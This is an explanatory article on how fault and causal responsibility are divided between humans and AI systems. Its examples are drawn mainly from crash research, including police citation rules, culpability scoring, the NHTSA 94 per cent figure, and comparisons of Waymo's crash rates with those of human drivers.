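# Attributing blame for harm in mixed human and AI systems

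## The question and the basic terms

When a person and an AI system both contribute to a harm, someone usually has to work out how much each contributed. A court needs an answer before it can award damages, and a regulator needs one before it can order a repair. The two contributions are seldom separate, because people supervise AI systems and share roads with them. A mistake by one often causes harm only because of something the other did or failed to do.

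Traffic researchers faced a similar problem long before driverless cars existed. Crashes commonly involve two drivers, so to learn which kinds of driver are dangerous, researchers had to find ways to assign fault between the two and to estimate how much each kind of driver was on the road. Their methods apply directly to crashes between driverless cars and human drivers. They are harder to apply to clinical tools, chatbots and software agents, because those fields often lack the records the methods depend on.

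### Two examples

In the first of two invented cases, the braking example, a driverless car is travelling along a city street at 30 miles per hour. A plastic bag blows across the road, the software classes it as a solid obstacle, and the car brakes hard. About 25 metres behind, another driver is reading a message on a phone. The gap is a little under two seconds' travel, enough for an attentive driver to stop, but this driver looks up too late and hits the driverless car, whose passenger suffers a neck injury.

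In the prescribing example, a doctor asks an AI tool what dose of a drug to give a patient with weak kidneys. The tool suggests twice the safe dose. The patient's record contains kidney results that would expose the error within a minute of reading, but the doctor is busy and the tool is usually right, so the doctor signs the prescription without checking them. The patient becomes seriously ill. Researchers call this automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output without doing the check that would have caught its error.

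Small changes to either example change the kind of harm. If the road behind the driverless car is empty and the braking itself throws the passenger forward, the harm comes from the AI alone. Mogg (2026), in *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, reported that hard braking had hurt test drivers at two American robotaxi companies. If instead the driverless car is waiting at a red light when the driver with the phone hits it, the harm comes from the human alone, because any car waiting there would have been hit. In the prescribing example, a tool that sets an infusion pump with no human check can cause harm by itself, and so can a doctor who mistypes a correct suggestion.

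In both stories as first told, though, the harm depends on both parties. An attentive driver would have stopped behind the braking car, and the inattentive driver would not have hit it if it had kept moving. This is interaction harm, which AI and human behaviour cause in combination and neither would cause alone. Statisticians have formal measures of it, but the basic check is to remove one party's error at a time and see whether the harm still occurs.

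The braking example closely resembles a case investigated by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2024) opened an investigation into two crashes in which a Zoox vehicle, driving itself, braked suddenly and the motorcyclist behind ran into it. The closing report, NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), found that Zoox vehicles "contributed to 4 collisions", three of them with injuries. The word "contributed" leaves open how much the riders did. According to the recall notice from NHTSA (2025), the vehicle might brake hard when a motorcyclist approached rapidly from behind. Unlike in the invented case, the rider's approach could therefore set off the braking that made it dangerous.

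### Who is driving

How much a human could have done to prevent a harm depends partly on what job the human had. The standard vocabulary for cars comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a one-page chart of the levels, draws the main line between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2 the human is driving, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel. A Level 2 car can steer and control its speed at the same time, but the human must supervise it constantly. At Level 3 the car drives itself under limited conditions and the human must take over on request. A Level 4 car also has limits, such as a particular part of a city, but within them it never requires a human to take over. Level 5 would have no such limits.

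Level 4 is the highest level of driving automation in use today, according to *Rise of the machines*, a crash study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). A Level 4 car may still carry a human supervisor during testing, so the level alone does not show whether anyone is at the wheel. Driver assistance means that a human must supervise the car. Driverless operation means that the car is driving itself with no human driver in it, though staff may still help it from a distance, as Teoh and colleagues use the term.

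The doctor in the prescribing example is in much the same position as a Level 2 driver, because the tool does part of the work and the human is there to catch its errors. Nobody in the driverless car has that job. The human whose attention lapsed was in another vehicle and had not agreed to supervise the driverless car.

### Fault, cause and blame

For crash records, fault means that someone broke a rule. The Iowa Code's *Following too closely* (2025) forbids drivers to follow another vehicle more closely than is "reasonable and prudent". A gap of twenty-five metres may be prudent for a driver who is watching the road, but hardly for one who is reading a phone. The vehicle in front can also be at fault, because the Iowa Code's *Stopping* (2025) forbids slowing suddenly without signalling to the driver behind when there is opportunity to do so. If the driverless car gave every signal the law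 requires, the fault lies with the human driver alone. If the car broke a rule, there is no driver to ticket. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) deals with this by letting police issue a notice of the alleged violation to the manufacturer, starting in July 2026.

Cause concerns what the outcome depended on. The usual legal test, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains, is whether the victim would have suffered the same harm but for the defendant's action. A but-for cause is a factor without which the harm would not have happened. The test relies on a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened had one thing been different. In the braking example, both the braking and the inattention pass, because the crash would not have happened if either had been absent. So it makes little sense to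 ask which of them was "the" cause, or to expect their shares to add up to 100 per cent. The plastic bag and the passenger's decision to go out that day pass the test too. Lawyers therefore also require proximate cause, which excludes causes too remote or coincidental to matter, though they have no equally precise definition of it.

Blame also depends on knowledge and duty. Chockler and Halpern (2018), in *Responsibility and Blame*, describe a doctor whose drug treatment kills a patient with high blood pressure. The treatment caused the death, but the doctor is perhaps not to blame if the doctor had no idea that the drug was dangerous for such patients. They add that in legal argument, what the doctor should have known may matter more than what the doctor did know. This counts against the doctor in the prescribing example, who had the kidney results to hand.

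An agent can also bear some blame for a harm it did not cause. Chockler and Halpern imagine ten marksmen who fire at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows who. That marksman alone causes the death, but before firing each had a one-in-ten chance of being him, so on their definition each bears a degree of blame of one tenth. The definition deliberately leaves out intentions and the alternatives open to the agent, both of which a moral verdict would need.

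If the manufacturer in the braking example had been receiving reports of needless braking for six months and had put off the repair, the rear driver would still be the only party at fault. The crash would still have depended on both the braking and the driver's inattention. But a good part of the blame would now fall on the manufacturer, even though it broke no traffic rule and had nobody on the road. The driver would keep some of the blame for choosing to read a phone at 30 miles per hour.

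Crash records show at least the first of these gaps. Teoh and colleagues read company reports of crashes involving Level 4 cars, some with a supervisor on board and some without, and selected those that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police. In 53 of these, one vehicle ran into the back of another. The Level 4 car struck the other vehicle in only 3, but the researchers judged that it was, or may have been, the primary contributor in 7. A rule that always faults the rear vehicle would have cleared the Level 4 car in at least four crashes where it may have contributed most.

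Public opinion is a poor substitute for this kind of analysis. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of mock jurors, draws on a psychological model in which people tend to blame unintended harms on whoever had both the obligation and the capacity to prevent them. The study cites less consistent results for machines. In one experiment, people blamed the automated member of a driving team less when both drivers had erred, and in another they blamed automated drivers more. Judgements of cause also vary with the kind of agent. In the experiments of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), when a human and an AI both intended a harm, participants assigned more of the causal responsibility to the human, even when the human was further from the outcome.

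### One case and many cases

Whether an AI caused harm in one case is a different question from how much harm it adds across a group, and the two need different evidence. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) calls the first a question about the causes of effects and the second a question about the effects of causes, and cites John Stuart Mill's 1843 remark that the effects of causes are far easier to study. To learn how an AI tool affects patients in general, researchers can compare many patients whose doctors used it with many whose doctors did not. But when one patient falls ill after a doctor used the tool, nobody can observe what would have happened to that patient if the doctor had not used it.

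American courts make much the same division. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), written for judges, assigns to epidemiology the question of general causation, which is whether an agent can cause a disease. Specific causation is whether it did so "in a particular individual", a phrase from an earlier edition that Schachtman Law's *Reference Manual* reproduces from a 2008 court decision. Asking how much harm an AI system adds goes a step beyond general causation, because the answer is an amount.

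The two questions can have answers that seem to conflict. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer crash involvements per mile than human drivers in the same areas. They also judged the Waymo car the primary contributor in 5 of its 64 involvements, and possibly in another 5. A passenger hurt in one of those crashes may be right to blame the car even if the fleet as a whole prevents injuries. Similarly, a tool that increases prescribing errors across a hospital may not have caused a given error.

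Few studies have addressed the group question for AI outside traffic. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which two-thirds of US physicians reported using AI in clinical practice, but argues that most experiments on AI look at one task over a short time. It compares this to studying diet by measuring a single meal in a laboratory.

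### Rates, ratios and comparison groups

A rate is the number of events divided by the exposure, the amount of opportunity for harm. Waymo's 64 crash involvements came in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. NHTSA warns on the page for its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that it has not adjusted its published crash counts for exposure, so a company may have more crashes only because it drove more miles.

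Interpreting a rate requires a control group, or comparison group, made up of people or vehicles without the thing under study. For Waymo, this group was human drivers in the same areas and years, who had 4.06 involvements per million miles. Dividing Waymo's rate of 1.28 by 4.06 gives a rate ratio of 0.32.

Relative risk is the same idea applied to probabilities. Suppose that doctors at a hospital write 1,000 prescriptions with an AI tool and 1,000 without it, each for a different patient. Twenty patients in the tool group come to harm, compared with 10 in the control group. The risks are 2 per cent and 1 per cent, so the relative risk is 2.

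The odds ratio compares odds, the number of patients who came to harm divided by the number who did not. Here the odds are 20 to 980 and 10 to 990, and their ratio is 2.02. The odds ratio is close to the relative risk when harm is rare, but the two differ more when harm is common. With 500 and 250 harmed patients instead of 20 and 10, the relative risk is still 2 but the odds ratio is 3. Researchers accept this because they can still estimate the odds ratio when they start from a list of harmed patients and pick a sample of unharmed ones. They cannot calculate a risk from such data, because their choice of sample sets the proportion of patients who were harmed.

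Confounding occurs when some other difference between the groups produces all or part of the apparent effect. Suppose that doctors at the invented hospital turn to the tool mostly for frail patients:

| Patients | Harmed, with the tool | Harmed, without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Frail | 18 of 600 (3%) | 6 of 200 (3%) |
| Others | 2 of 400 (0.5%) | 4 of 800 (0.5%) |
| All | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |

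The tool makes no difference among frail patients or among the others, so the doubled risk comes entirely from differences between the patients. The Waymo comparison may also contain some confounding. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Teoh and colleagues had no mileage figures by speed limit, so they could not tell how much of the difference in crash rates came from the roads.

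### Why traffic research comes first

Traffic offers what this kind of analysis needs most: many events, two or more parties in most of them, and records that go back a long way. The human data in the Waymo comparison alone covered about 900,000 crash involvements from parts of three states over four years, about 85 per cent of them in crashes with two or more vehicles. When a crash involves a second driver, researchers can compare the two, and the driver who did nothing wrong can help show who else was using the road. The rules of fault are also old; Iowa's code has banned following too closely since 1939. Records on driverless cars are improving, since California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) requires companies to report hard braking and miles travelled. Chatbots have no comparable data. As Parikh and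 colleagues point out, most of what researchers know about AI use comes from the platforms' own data, which cover only active users and leave out everyone with whom they might be compared.

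## Fault: how crash researchers decide who was responsible

Crash researchers begin by using a rule to classify one driver in a crash as responsible, or at fault, and another as not at fault. The study's estimates depend on this classification. To make it, researchers can use the police officer's decision to issue a citation, look for a hazardous action in the officer's report, or score the circumstances of the crash themselves.

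### Police citations

An officer attends the crash and decides whether to ticket anyone for a moving violation, such as running a red light. The researcher later marks each ticketed driver as at fault and each unticketed driver as not at fault, which takes little work because the officer has already judged them. If the study needs one at-fault driver and one not-at-fault driver per crash, the researcher drops the crashes in which both drivers or neither got a ticket.

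Using citations to assign fault also misses most of the drivers who did something wrong. Curry and colleagues, in *Statistical implications of using moving violations to determine crash responsibility*, studied crashes involving young drivers in New Jersey in 2010 and 2011. Half of the drivers had a contributing action on the crash report, such as inattention or failure to yield, but only 18 per cent of all drivers received a citation. Of the drivers with a recorded action, only 32.2 per cent were cited.

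Curry and colleagues found that, among drivers with a recorded action, officers were more likely to cite younger drivers, men, and drivers in single-vehicle or more severe crashes. Officers almost never cited drivers who died, presumably because those drivers could no longer be fined. If chance alone decided who escaped a ticket, it would mainly blur the comparison, by putting many drivers who had made mistakes in the not-at-fault group.

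Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women each make a mistake that leads to a crash, and that officers cite 40 per cent of the men and 25 per cent of the women. A study that relies on citations will count 400 at-fault men and 250 at-fault women. Men will seem 1.6 times as likely as women to cause a crash, although the whole difference comes from how often officers cited each group.

### Recorded hazardous actions

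Police report forms usually have a separate field for what each driver did, such as speeding, failing to yield or turning improperly. Under the hazardous-action rule, a driver is at fault if the officer recorded any action that led directly to the collision, and not at fault otherwise. The rule can cover careless driving that breaks no law, and it does not depend on whether the officer wrote a ticket. *Unlicensed driving among young drivers in North Carolina* used it for that reason. The study kept only crashes in which one driver had clearly contributed, leaving 90,467 two-vehicle crashes over 26 years.

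The weak point is the quality of the records. According to *The difference in quasi-induced exposure to crashes involving various hazardous driving actions*, about 4.2 per cent of the information on drivers' actions is missing from Michigan's crash data, and another 5.2 per cent of actions are recorded as "others" because nobody could identify them. The rule for assigning fault also affects how many crashes a study can use. In *Driver Liability Assessment in Vehicle Collisions in Spain*, a rule that considered only driving and speeding offences yielded usable cases from 72 per cent of records, compared with 84 per cent under the study's own broader procedure. Fault still depends on the judgement of an officer who usually arrived after the crash and relied on accounts from the people able to talk.

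### Culpability scoring

Culpability scoring moves part of that judgement from the officer to the researcher. The assessor starts by assuming the driver was responsible, then adds up points for circumstances that excuse the driver. Robertson and Drummer, two Australian forensic scientists, published the method in 1994, and later researchers adapted it for Canada and France.

Drummer, Gerostamoulos and colleagues (2004), in *The involvement of drugs in drivers of motor vehicles*, list its eight factors:

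- the condition of the road
- the condition of the vehicle
- driving conditions
- the type of crash
- what witnesses saw
- whether the driver obeyed road law
- the difficulty of the driving task
- the driver's level of fatigue

A factor earns more points if it excuses the driver, so a higher total means a less responsible driver. Drivers who score below 13 are culpable, those from 13 to 15 are contributory, and those above 15 are non-culpable. *The distracted mind on the wheel* used the French adaptation, which scores each factor from 1 to 3 or from 1 to 4. French police records do not cover fatigue or witnesses' observations, so this version adds up six factors and multiplies the total by 8/6 to keep the original scale.

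Scoring by hand is slow because someone has to read every file. Brubacher, Chan and Asbridge (2012), in *Development and Validation of a Crash Culpability Scoring Tool*, automated it for police reports in British Columbia and added winter driving conditions, which the Australian method did not handle well. Their tool applies fixed rules to the coded fields of the report and ignores the officer's free text. They first ran it on 73 collisions that two experts had also judged, and adjusted it where its results differed from theirs. They then tried it on 96 new crashes, a fairer test because they had not adjusted the tool to fit them. Agreement with the experts was 0.84 on the kappa statistic, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This result shows only that the tool reproduces expert opinion. As a separate check, the researchers applied the tool to 2,086 drivers with known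 blood alcohol levels, and the odds of culpability rose with the amount of alcohol.

The finished tool has seven factors. It leaves out fatigue and witnesses, and adds the contributions of other parties. *Syncope and subsequent traffic crash* (Staples, Erdelyi and colleagues, 2023) gives a scale of total scores from 7 to 35. Drivers who score 13 or less are classed as responsible, and those who score 16 or more as non-responsible. Drivers in between have "indeterminate responsibility" and are excluded from the study.

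In the braking example, the driver with the phone and the driverless car might score as follows. The points are illustrative, assuming that each factor runs from 1 to 5 and that the driverless car broke no traffic law.

| Factor | Rear driver | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| Road type | 1 | 1 |
| Driving conditions | 1 | 1 |
| Vehicle condition | 1 | 1 |
| Obedience to road law | 1 | 5 |
| Driving task | 1 | 1 |
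| Collision type | 1 | 5 |
| Contributions from other parties | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 10 (responsible) | 19 (non-responsible) |

The 4 points the rear driver gets for the needless braking don't change the result, and even the full 5 would bring the total only to 11. On this scale, another party's mistake alone can never excuse a driver. If the road were icy, the rear driver would get 5 points for driving conditions. That would raise the total to 14 and remove the driver from the study, although the phone and the braking would be the same. The driverless car's result could also change easily. If the sudden stop broke the law, the car's score for obedience falls to 1 and its total to 15, which is indeterminate.

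Vehicle condition is a difficult factor to score when software drives the car. A human driver whose brakes seized would deserve mitigating points, but a software fault can hardly count as mitigation, because it is a fault in the driver.

### Responsibility studies of drugs

Researchers developed culpability scoring mainly to find out which drugs make driving dangerous. If a drug raises the risk of causing a crash, it should be more common among culpable drivers than among non-culpable ones, whose crashes were caused by someone or something else. A study that tests this is called a responsibility study. It doesn't need blood samples from drivers who never crashed, because it uses the non-culpable drivers as the comparison group instead.

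Drummer and colleagues applied the method to 3,398 drivers who died in three Australian states during the 1990s. They scored each driver from the coroner's file and added the toxicology results only afterwards. Half of the drivers had taken neither alcohol nor drugs, and served as the control group:

| Drivers | Culpable | Contributory | Non-culpable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alcohol or drugs | 1,214 | 114 | 376 |
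| Alcohol, drugs or both | 1,487 | 74 | 133 |

The control group had 3.2 culpable drivers for every non-culpable one, and the other group had 11.2. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an unadjusted odds ratio of about 3.5. The researchers then adjusted for age, sex, type of crash, state and year. For drivers with a blood alcohol level of at least 0.05 per cent, the adjusted odds ratio was 6.0, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly the range of values compatible with the data) of 4.0 to 9.1. For drivers with THC, the main active ingredient of cannabis, and no other drug, the ratio was 2.7 (1.02 to 7.0). At THC levels of 5 nanograms per millilitre of blood or more, it was 6.6 (1.5 to 28).

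The THC results depend on very few drivers. Of the 58 with THC alone in their blood, only 5 were non-culpable. Reclassifying three of the culpable drivers as non-culpable would cut the unadjusted odds ratio from 3.2 to 1.9.

Brubacher, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Cannabis use as a risk factor for causing motor vehicle crashes*, studied drivers in British Columbia who were injured but survived. They tested blood left over from hospital care and used police reports to decide who was responsible. Both were available for 2,318 drivers. For alcohol at or above 0.08 per cent, the odds ratio was 6.00 (3.87 to 9.75), much like the Australian figure. They found no increase in risk below 5 nanograms of THC, and at 5 or above the odds ratio was 1.74 (0.59 to 6.36). That range includes both no effect and the Australian estimate of 2.7 for THC in general, so the two studies do not clearly contradict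 each other.

*The culpability of drivers killed in New Zealand road crashes*, a study of 1,046 drivers, is harder to reconcile with the Australian study. Its odds ratio was 1.0 (0.4 to 2.4) for drivers above 5 nanograms and 3.1 (0.9 to 10) for those below 2, the reverse of the expected pattern if more cannabis meant more danger. The method detects the large effect of alcohol every time, but its results for a smaller effect, such as that of cannabis, seem to vary with the sample and the scoring.

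Even a reliable odds ratio is easy to misread. The odds ratio of 6 for alcohol among the Australian drivers is far above the relative risk, because culpability was so common. Excluding contributory drivers, 97 per cent of the drinkers were culpable, compared with 76 per cent of the control group. If the non-culpable drivers do represent ordinary traffic, the odds ratio estimates how much drinking multiplies the risk of a culpable crash for the same amount of driving.

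The risk of any crash, culpable or not, rises by less. Suppose that sober drivers have 100 fatal crashes, 76 culpable and 24 not. The same amount of driving by drinkers would produce 6 × 76 = 456 culpable crashes and, if drinkers are no worse at avoiding other people's mistakes, 24 non-culpable ones. The total is 480, or 4.8 times as many. Røgeberg (2019), in *A meta-analysis of the crash risk of cannabis-positive drivers in culpability studies*, argues that readers often mistake the larger number, here 6, for the increase in total crash risk, and calls this error "interpretational bias".

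### What happens to shared fault

Drummer and colleagues left the 188 contributory drivers out of all these Australian odds ratios. This made little difference to the estimated effect of alcohol and drugs. The unadjusted odds ratio was 3.5, and it would have been 3.3 with the contributory drivers counted as culpable, or 2.9 with them counted as non-culpable. But the exclusion also removed the cases of shared fault, which were among the most useful for studying how two parties produce a harm together.

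The loss can be much larger. Staples and colleagues studied whether people who had recently fainted were more likely to cause crashes, and had to drop 132 of 475 drivers as indeterminate. When they tried other cut-offs, widening the indeterminate band changed the odds ratio from 1.31 to 0.65, and narrowing it changed the odds ratio to 1.49. All three estimates were too imprecise to show an effect in either direction, but it is uncomfortable that they fell above or below 1 depending on the cut-off.

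In *Cannabis, alcohol and fatal road accidents*, Martin, Gadegbeku and colleagues (2017) instead counted drivers who shared responsibility as responsible. Experts had graded 4,059 drivers in French fatal crashes on a five-step scale from totally responsible to not at all responsible. The researchers reasoned that crashes often need several factors at once, and that removing one is usually enough to prevent the crash. This is the but-for test applied to driving errors, so a researcher could hold both parties in the braking example responsible.

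### When the assessor knows about the drug

An assessor who counts drinking or drug use as evidence of fault assumes what a responsibility study is meant to test, which is whether drivers who use these substances are more often responsible for crashes. Martin and colleagues therefore insist that the assessor judge only what the driver did, such as braking too late or ignoring a traffic light, and not why. Otherwise, they warn, the study would greatly overestimate the effect of the drug.

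Suppose a drug has no effect on driving, and a set of crashes involves 100 drivers who used it and 100 who didn't, with 60 in each group truly culpable. An assessor who knows which drivers used the drug gives them less benefit of the doubt and wrongly blames 20 of the 40 innocent ones. The users' apparent odds of culpability are then 80 to 20, compared with 60 to 40 for the non-users. The assessor's bias alone has produced an odds ratio of 2.7, the same as the Australian estimate for THC.

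Scoring before the toxicology results arrive, as Drummer and colleagues did, prevents the most direct form of this error, but what the police officer knew can still affect the score. An officer who smells alcohol on a driver may look harder for a traffic offence, and the offence is then scored as a neutral fact. Automated scoring has the same weakness because it uses the officer's entries. The same problem would arise with AI if an assessor who distrusted driverless cars knew which vehicle had no driver.

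### The critical reason and the 94 per cent claim

The best-known American statistic about fault comes from NHTSA's *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008), which was not meant to assign fault. Between 2005 and 2007, researchers monitored police and ambulance radio and went straight to crash scenes, where they interviewed drivers and witnesses and examined the vehicles and the road. For each crash, they identified the critical event, which made the crash imminent, and the critical reason, which was the immediate reason for that event and often the last failure in the chain leading to it. They normally assigned each crash one critical reason and listed other factors separately. The choice of critical reason can be subjective, according to the report.

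Two of the report's cases show how much depended on that choice. In one, a pickup truck with badly worn rear tyres lost control in the rain while overtaking. The researchers recorded driver error, going too fast for the conditions, as the critical reason and the tyres as an associated factor. In the other, a driver went through a stop sign that overgrown branches had completely covered. The researchers recorded the obscured sign as the critical reason, although they also noted that the driver was inattentive and did not know the road.

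NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), a two-page summary, assigned the critical reason to the driver in 94 per cent of crashes, to the vehicle in 2 per cent and to the environment in 2 per cent. In the rest, the reason was unknown. It warned that the critical reason was "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash". It said the researchers had not inspected vehicles in detail, so they mostly found faults visible from the outside, such as bad tyres.

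Later uses of the number left out the warning. According to an Associated Press story in the Sentinel Colorado in January 2022, the US transport department and state agencies came to say that 94 per cent of serious crashes happen "due to human error", often while promoting automated vehicles. NHTSA called this a "tragic fact" on its website, as quoted in Vice's *Famous statistic blaming car crashes on human error is wrong*. A Maine resident cited the figure in testimony to the state legislature as evidence that vehicle inspections do not make roads safer, even though the survey had included no detailed inspections. NHTSA told the Associated Press that it would change the wording on its site.

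Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, has led the criticism. In *Opening Remarks on the Investigation into the Midair Collision over the Potomac* (Homendy, 2026), she argued that human error in a complex system "isn't a cause; it's a consequence" of deeper failures. Her examples included a train that hit a dump truck at a crossing in Mendon, Missouri, in 2022. Investigators found that the crossing's design made it hard to see trains coming and hard for heavy trucks to stop, when they could have blamed the truck driver. The state was then able to deal with that crossing and 49 others.

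The Indiana Tri-Level Study of 1979, an earlier source for similar figures, also attributed most crashes mainly to human behaviour. David Shinar, one of its researchers, said that people often cited it for the wrong reason. Visual Expert, a consultant's website, quotes him as saying that the study identified behaviour that, had it been different, would have prevented the accident. That makes the driver a but-for cause, though not necessarily the only one. Homendy's phrase goes too far in the other direction, because an error can be both a consequence of bad design and a cause of the crash. At Mendon, either a better crossing or a driver who stopped might have prevented the collision.

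So the 94 per cent figure does not show that roads or vehicles contributed to only 6 per cent of crashes. It also does not show that automation would prevent 94 per cent of crashes, because that depends on what an automated car would have done in the driver's place. Automated cars can make mistakes that few human drivers would, such as braking hard for a plastic bag.

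## Exposure measured in miles: crash rates of driverless cars

A fault rule can assign blame among the drivers in a crash, but it can't show how often each kind of driver crashes. For that, researchers need a crash rate, which is the number of crashes divided by exposure, usually measured in miles driven. Driverless fleets suit this measure because their operators know exactly how far the cars have driven. It is harder to find a human crash rate that covers the same kinds of crash on the same kinds of road.

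### What has to match

Crash rates for driverless cars and human drivers must use the same unit to be comparable. On its safety data page, Waymo illustrates this with national figures for 2022, when American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A driverless fleet counts each of its own cars that crashes, so 3.3 is the right comparison. Using 1.9 would make an average fleet appear to crash over 70 per cent more often than human drivers.

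Crash risk varies by place and road type. Waymo's driverless cars did not drive on freeways between 2021 and 2024, but 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the same areas happened on freeways. A fair comparison has to exclude both freeway crashes and freeway miles from the human figures.

Reporting thresholds differ even more. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes in which the automation was on within 30 seconds of the impact. Until June 2025, the order covered any physical contact, however slight. Human drivers generally have to report a crash to the police only if it causes injury or damage above a set amount, which is $1,000 in California and Texas and $300 in Arizona. Many don't report even these crashes, some to keep their insurance premiums down, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's news release *Waymo's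 driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). About half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported.

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by comparing only severe crashes, which people are more likely to report, though that leaves far fewer to count. They also need a measure of severity that means the same thing for automated and human-driven cars. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), an independent analysis of the federal reports, found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. Operators collect an automated car that can't resume driving itself even if the damage is slight, so a tow is poor evidence of a serious crash.

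### The insurance institute's study

The study by Teoh and colleagues is the most thorough attempt at such a match by researchers outside the industry. The researchers worked for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is funded by American car insurers and paid for the study. They started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. These records covered only 977 incidents, because companies often file several updates on one crash and two companies may report the same crash.

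The three researchers read the company's narrative of each incident. They removed 239 incidents that took place off public roads, happened while a human was driving, or were not really crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car. They also removed two with too little narrative to judge, which left 736.

For each of these, the researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. If two of the three researchers agreed, their answer stood, and all three discussed the rest. They answered yes for 80 incidents, maybe for 79 and no for 577. They kept the 159 yes and maybe incidents, 64 of which involved Waymo cars in driverless operation. Only Waymo had usable mileage figures, so the crash rates were calculated from those 64.

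The human figures came from police reports and federal mileage estimates for the same four urban areas, without freeways. They covered 222 billion miles.

| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
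| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

The overall ratio of 0.32 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40. Waymo drove a larger share of its miles in San Francisco than human drivers did, and the human crash rate there was low, but this hardly affects the result. If human drivers had driven Waymo's miles in each area at that area's human crash rate, they would have had about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, a third as many. The Austin figures are based on two crashes, so they show very little.

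The judgement about police reporting affects the crash rate much more. Of the 736 incidents, 372 involved a driverless Waymo. Counting all 372 would give a rate of about 7.4 per million miles, 1.8 times the human rate. Counting only the 25 that the researchers marked as a definite yes for police reporting would give 0.5, about an eighth of the human rate.

The federal reports also record signs of police involvement, which provide a check on where the researchers drew the line. These signs were present in 16 per cent of the "no" incidents, 42 per cent of the "maybe" incidents and 68 per cent of the "yes" incidents. Teoh and colleagues take this as a sign that their count was, if anything, too high. But the "no" group is so large that 16 per cent of it is about 92 incidents. Across all three groups, roughly 180 incidents showed signs of police involvement, compared with the 159 that the researchers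 counted. If the same proportion held for driverless Waymos, the ratio would rise from 0.32 to about 0.36, which would not change the conclusion.

### Hitting and being hit

Every rear-end crash between two vehicles has one that strikes and one that is struck, so human drivers have the same rate for both, 0.43 per million miles. Waymo's driverless cars ran into the vehicle ahead twice, a rate ratio of 0.09 compared with human drivers (0.02 to 0.37). Other vehicles ran into the back of them 13 times, a ratio of 0.60 (0.35 to 1.03).

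The interval for being struck includes 1, so the data are compatible with a large reduction or with none. Frequent needless braking, as in the earlier example, should raise this ratio. There is no sign that it raised the ratio above 1, the human level, although some of the 13 crashes may still have happened because a Waymo braked needlessly.

The ratio was 0.39 (0.26 to 0.59) for crashes at an angle, mostly at junctions, and 0.15 (0.06 to 0.40) for single-vehicle crashes. It was 1.19 for crashes with cyclists, but there were only three of these, and the interval ran from 0.38 to 3.69.

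The researchers also judged whether the automated car was the primary contributor to each crash. Across all companies, including cars with a human supervisor on board, they answered yes or maybe in 23 of the 159 police-reportable crashes, or 14 per cent. For driverless Waymos, the figure was 10 of 64, or 16 per cent.

### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which its staff compile from the same federal reports using methods from their peer-reviewed papers. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million driverless miles, more than five times the distance in the insurance institute's study.

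| Outcome of the crash | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the third of injury crashes that go unreported, and it adjusts the human rates to give more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The correction for unreported crashes explains nearly all the difference between Waymo's human injury rate and the insurance institute's in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but only a small part of it in San Francisco. The institute's human rate in San Francisco was 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, or about 1.9 after the same correction, while Waymo's human rate is 6.71.

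Much of that gap probably comes from geography, though the two sources also cover different years. The institute's figures cover the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars drove mainly in the dense city. Waymo's cars had 76 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the institute's figures and 90 per cent fewer on Waymo's own. But choosing the wrong part of a region can change the human crash rate several times over.

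By Waymo's figures, the reduction is smallest for rear-end crashes. Human drivers would have had 169 rear-end crashes with injuries over the same distance, and Waymo had 88. For injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, the figures are 404 and 15. Rear-end crashes make up about half of all Waymo's injury crashes, and the company does not say how many of them involved a Waymo hitting the vehicle ahead.

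### Insurance claims as a substitute for fault

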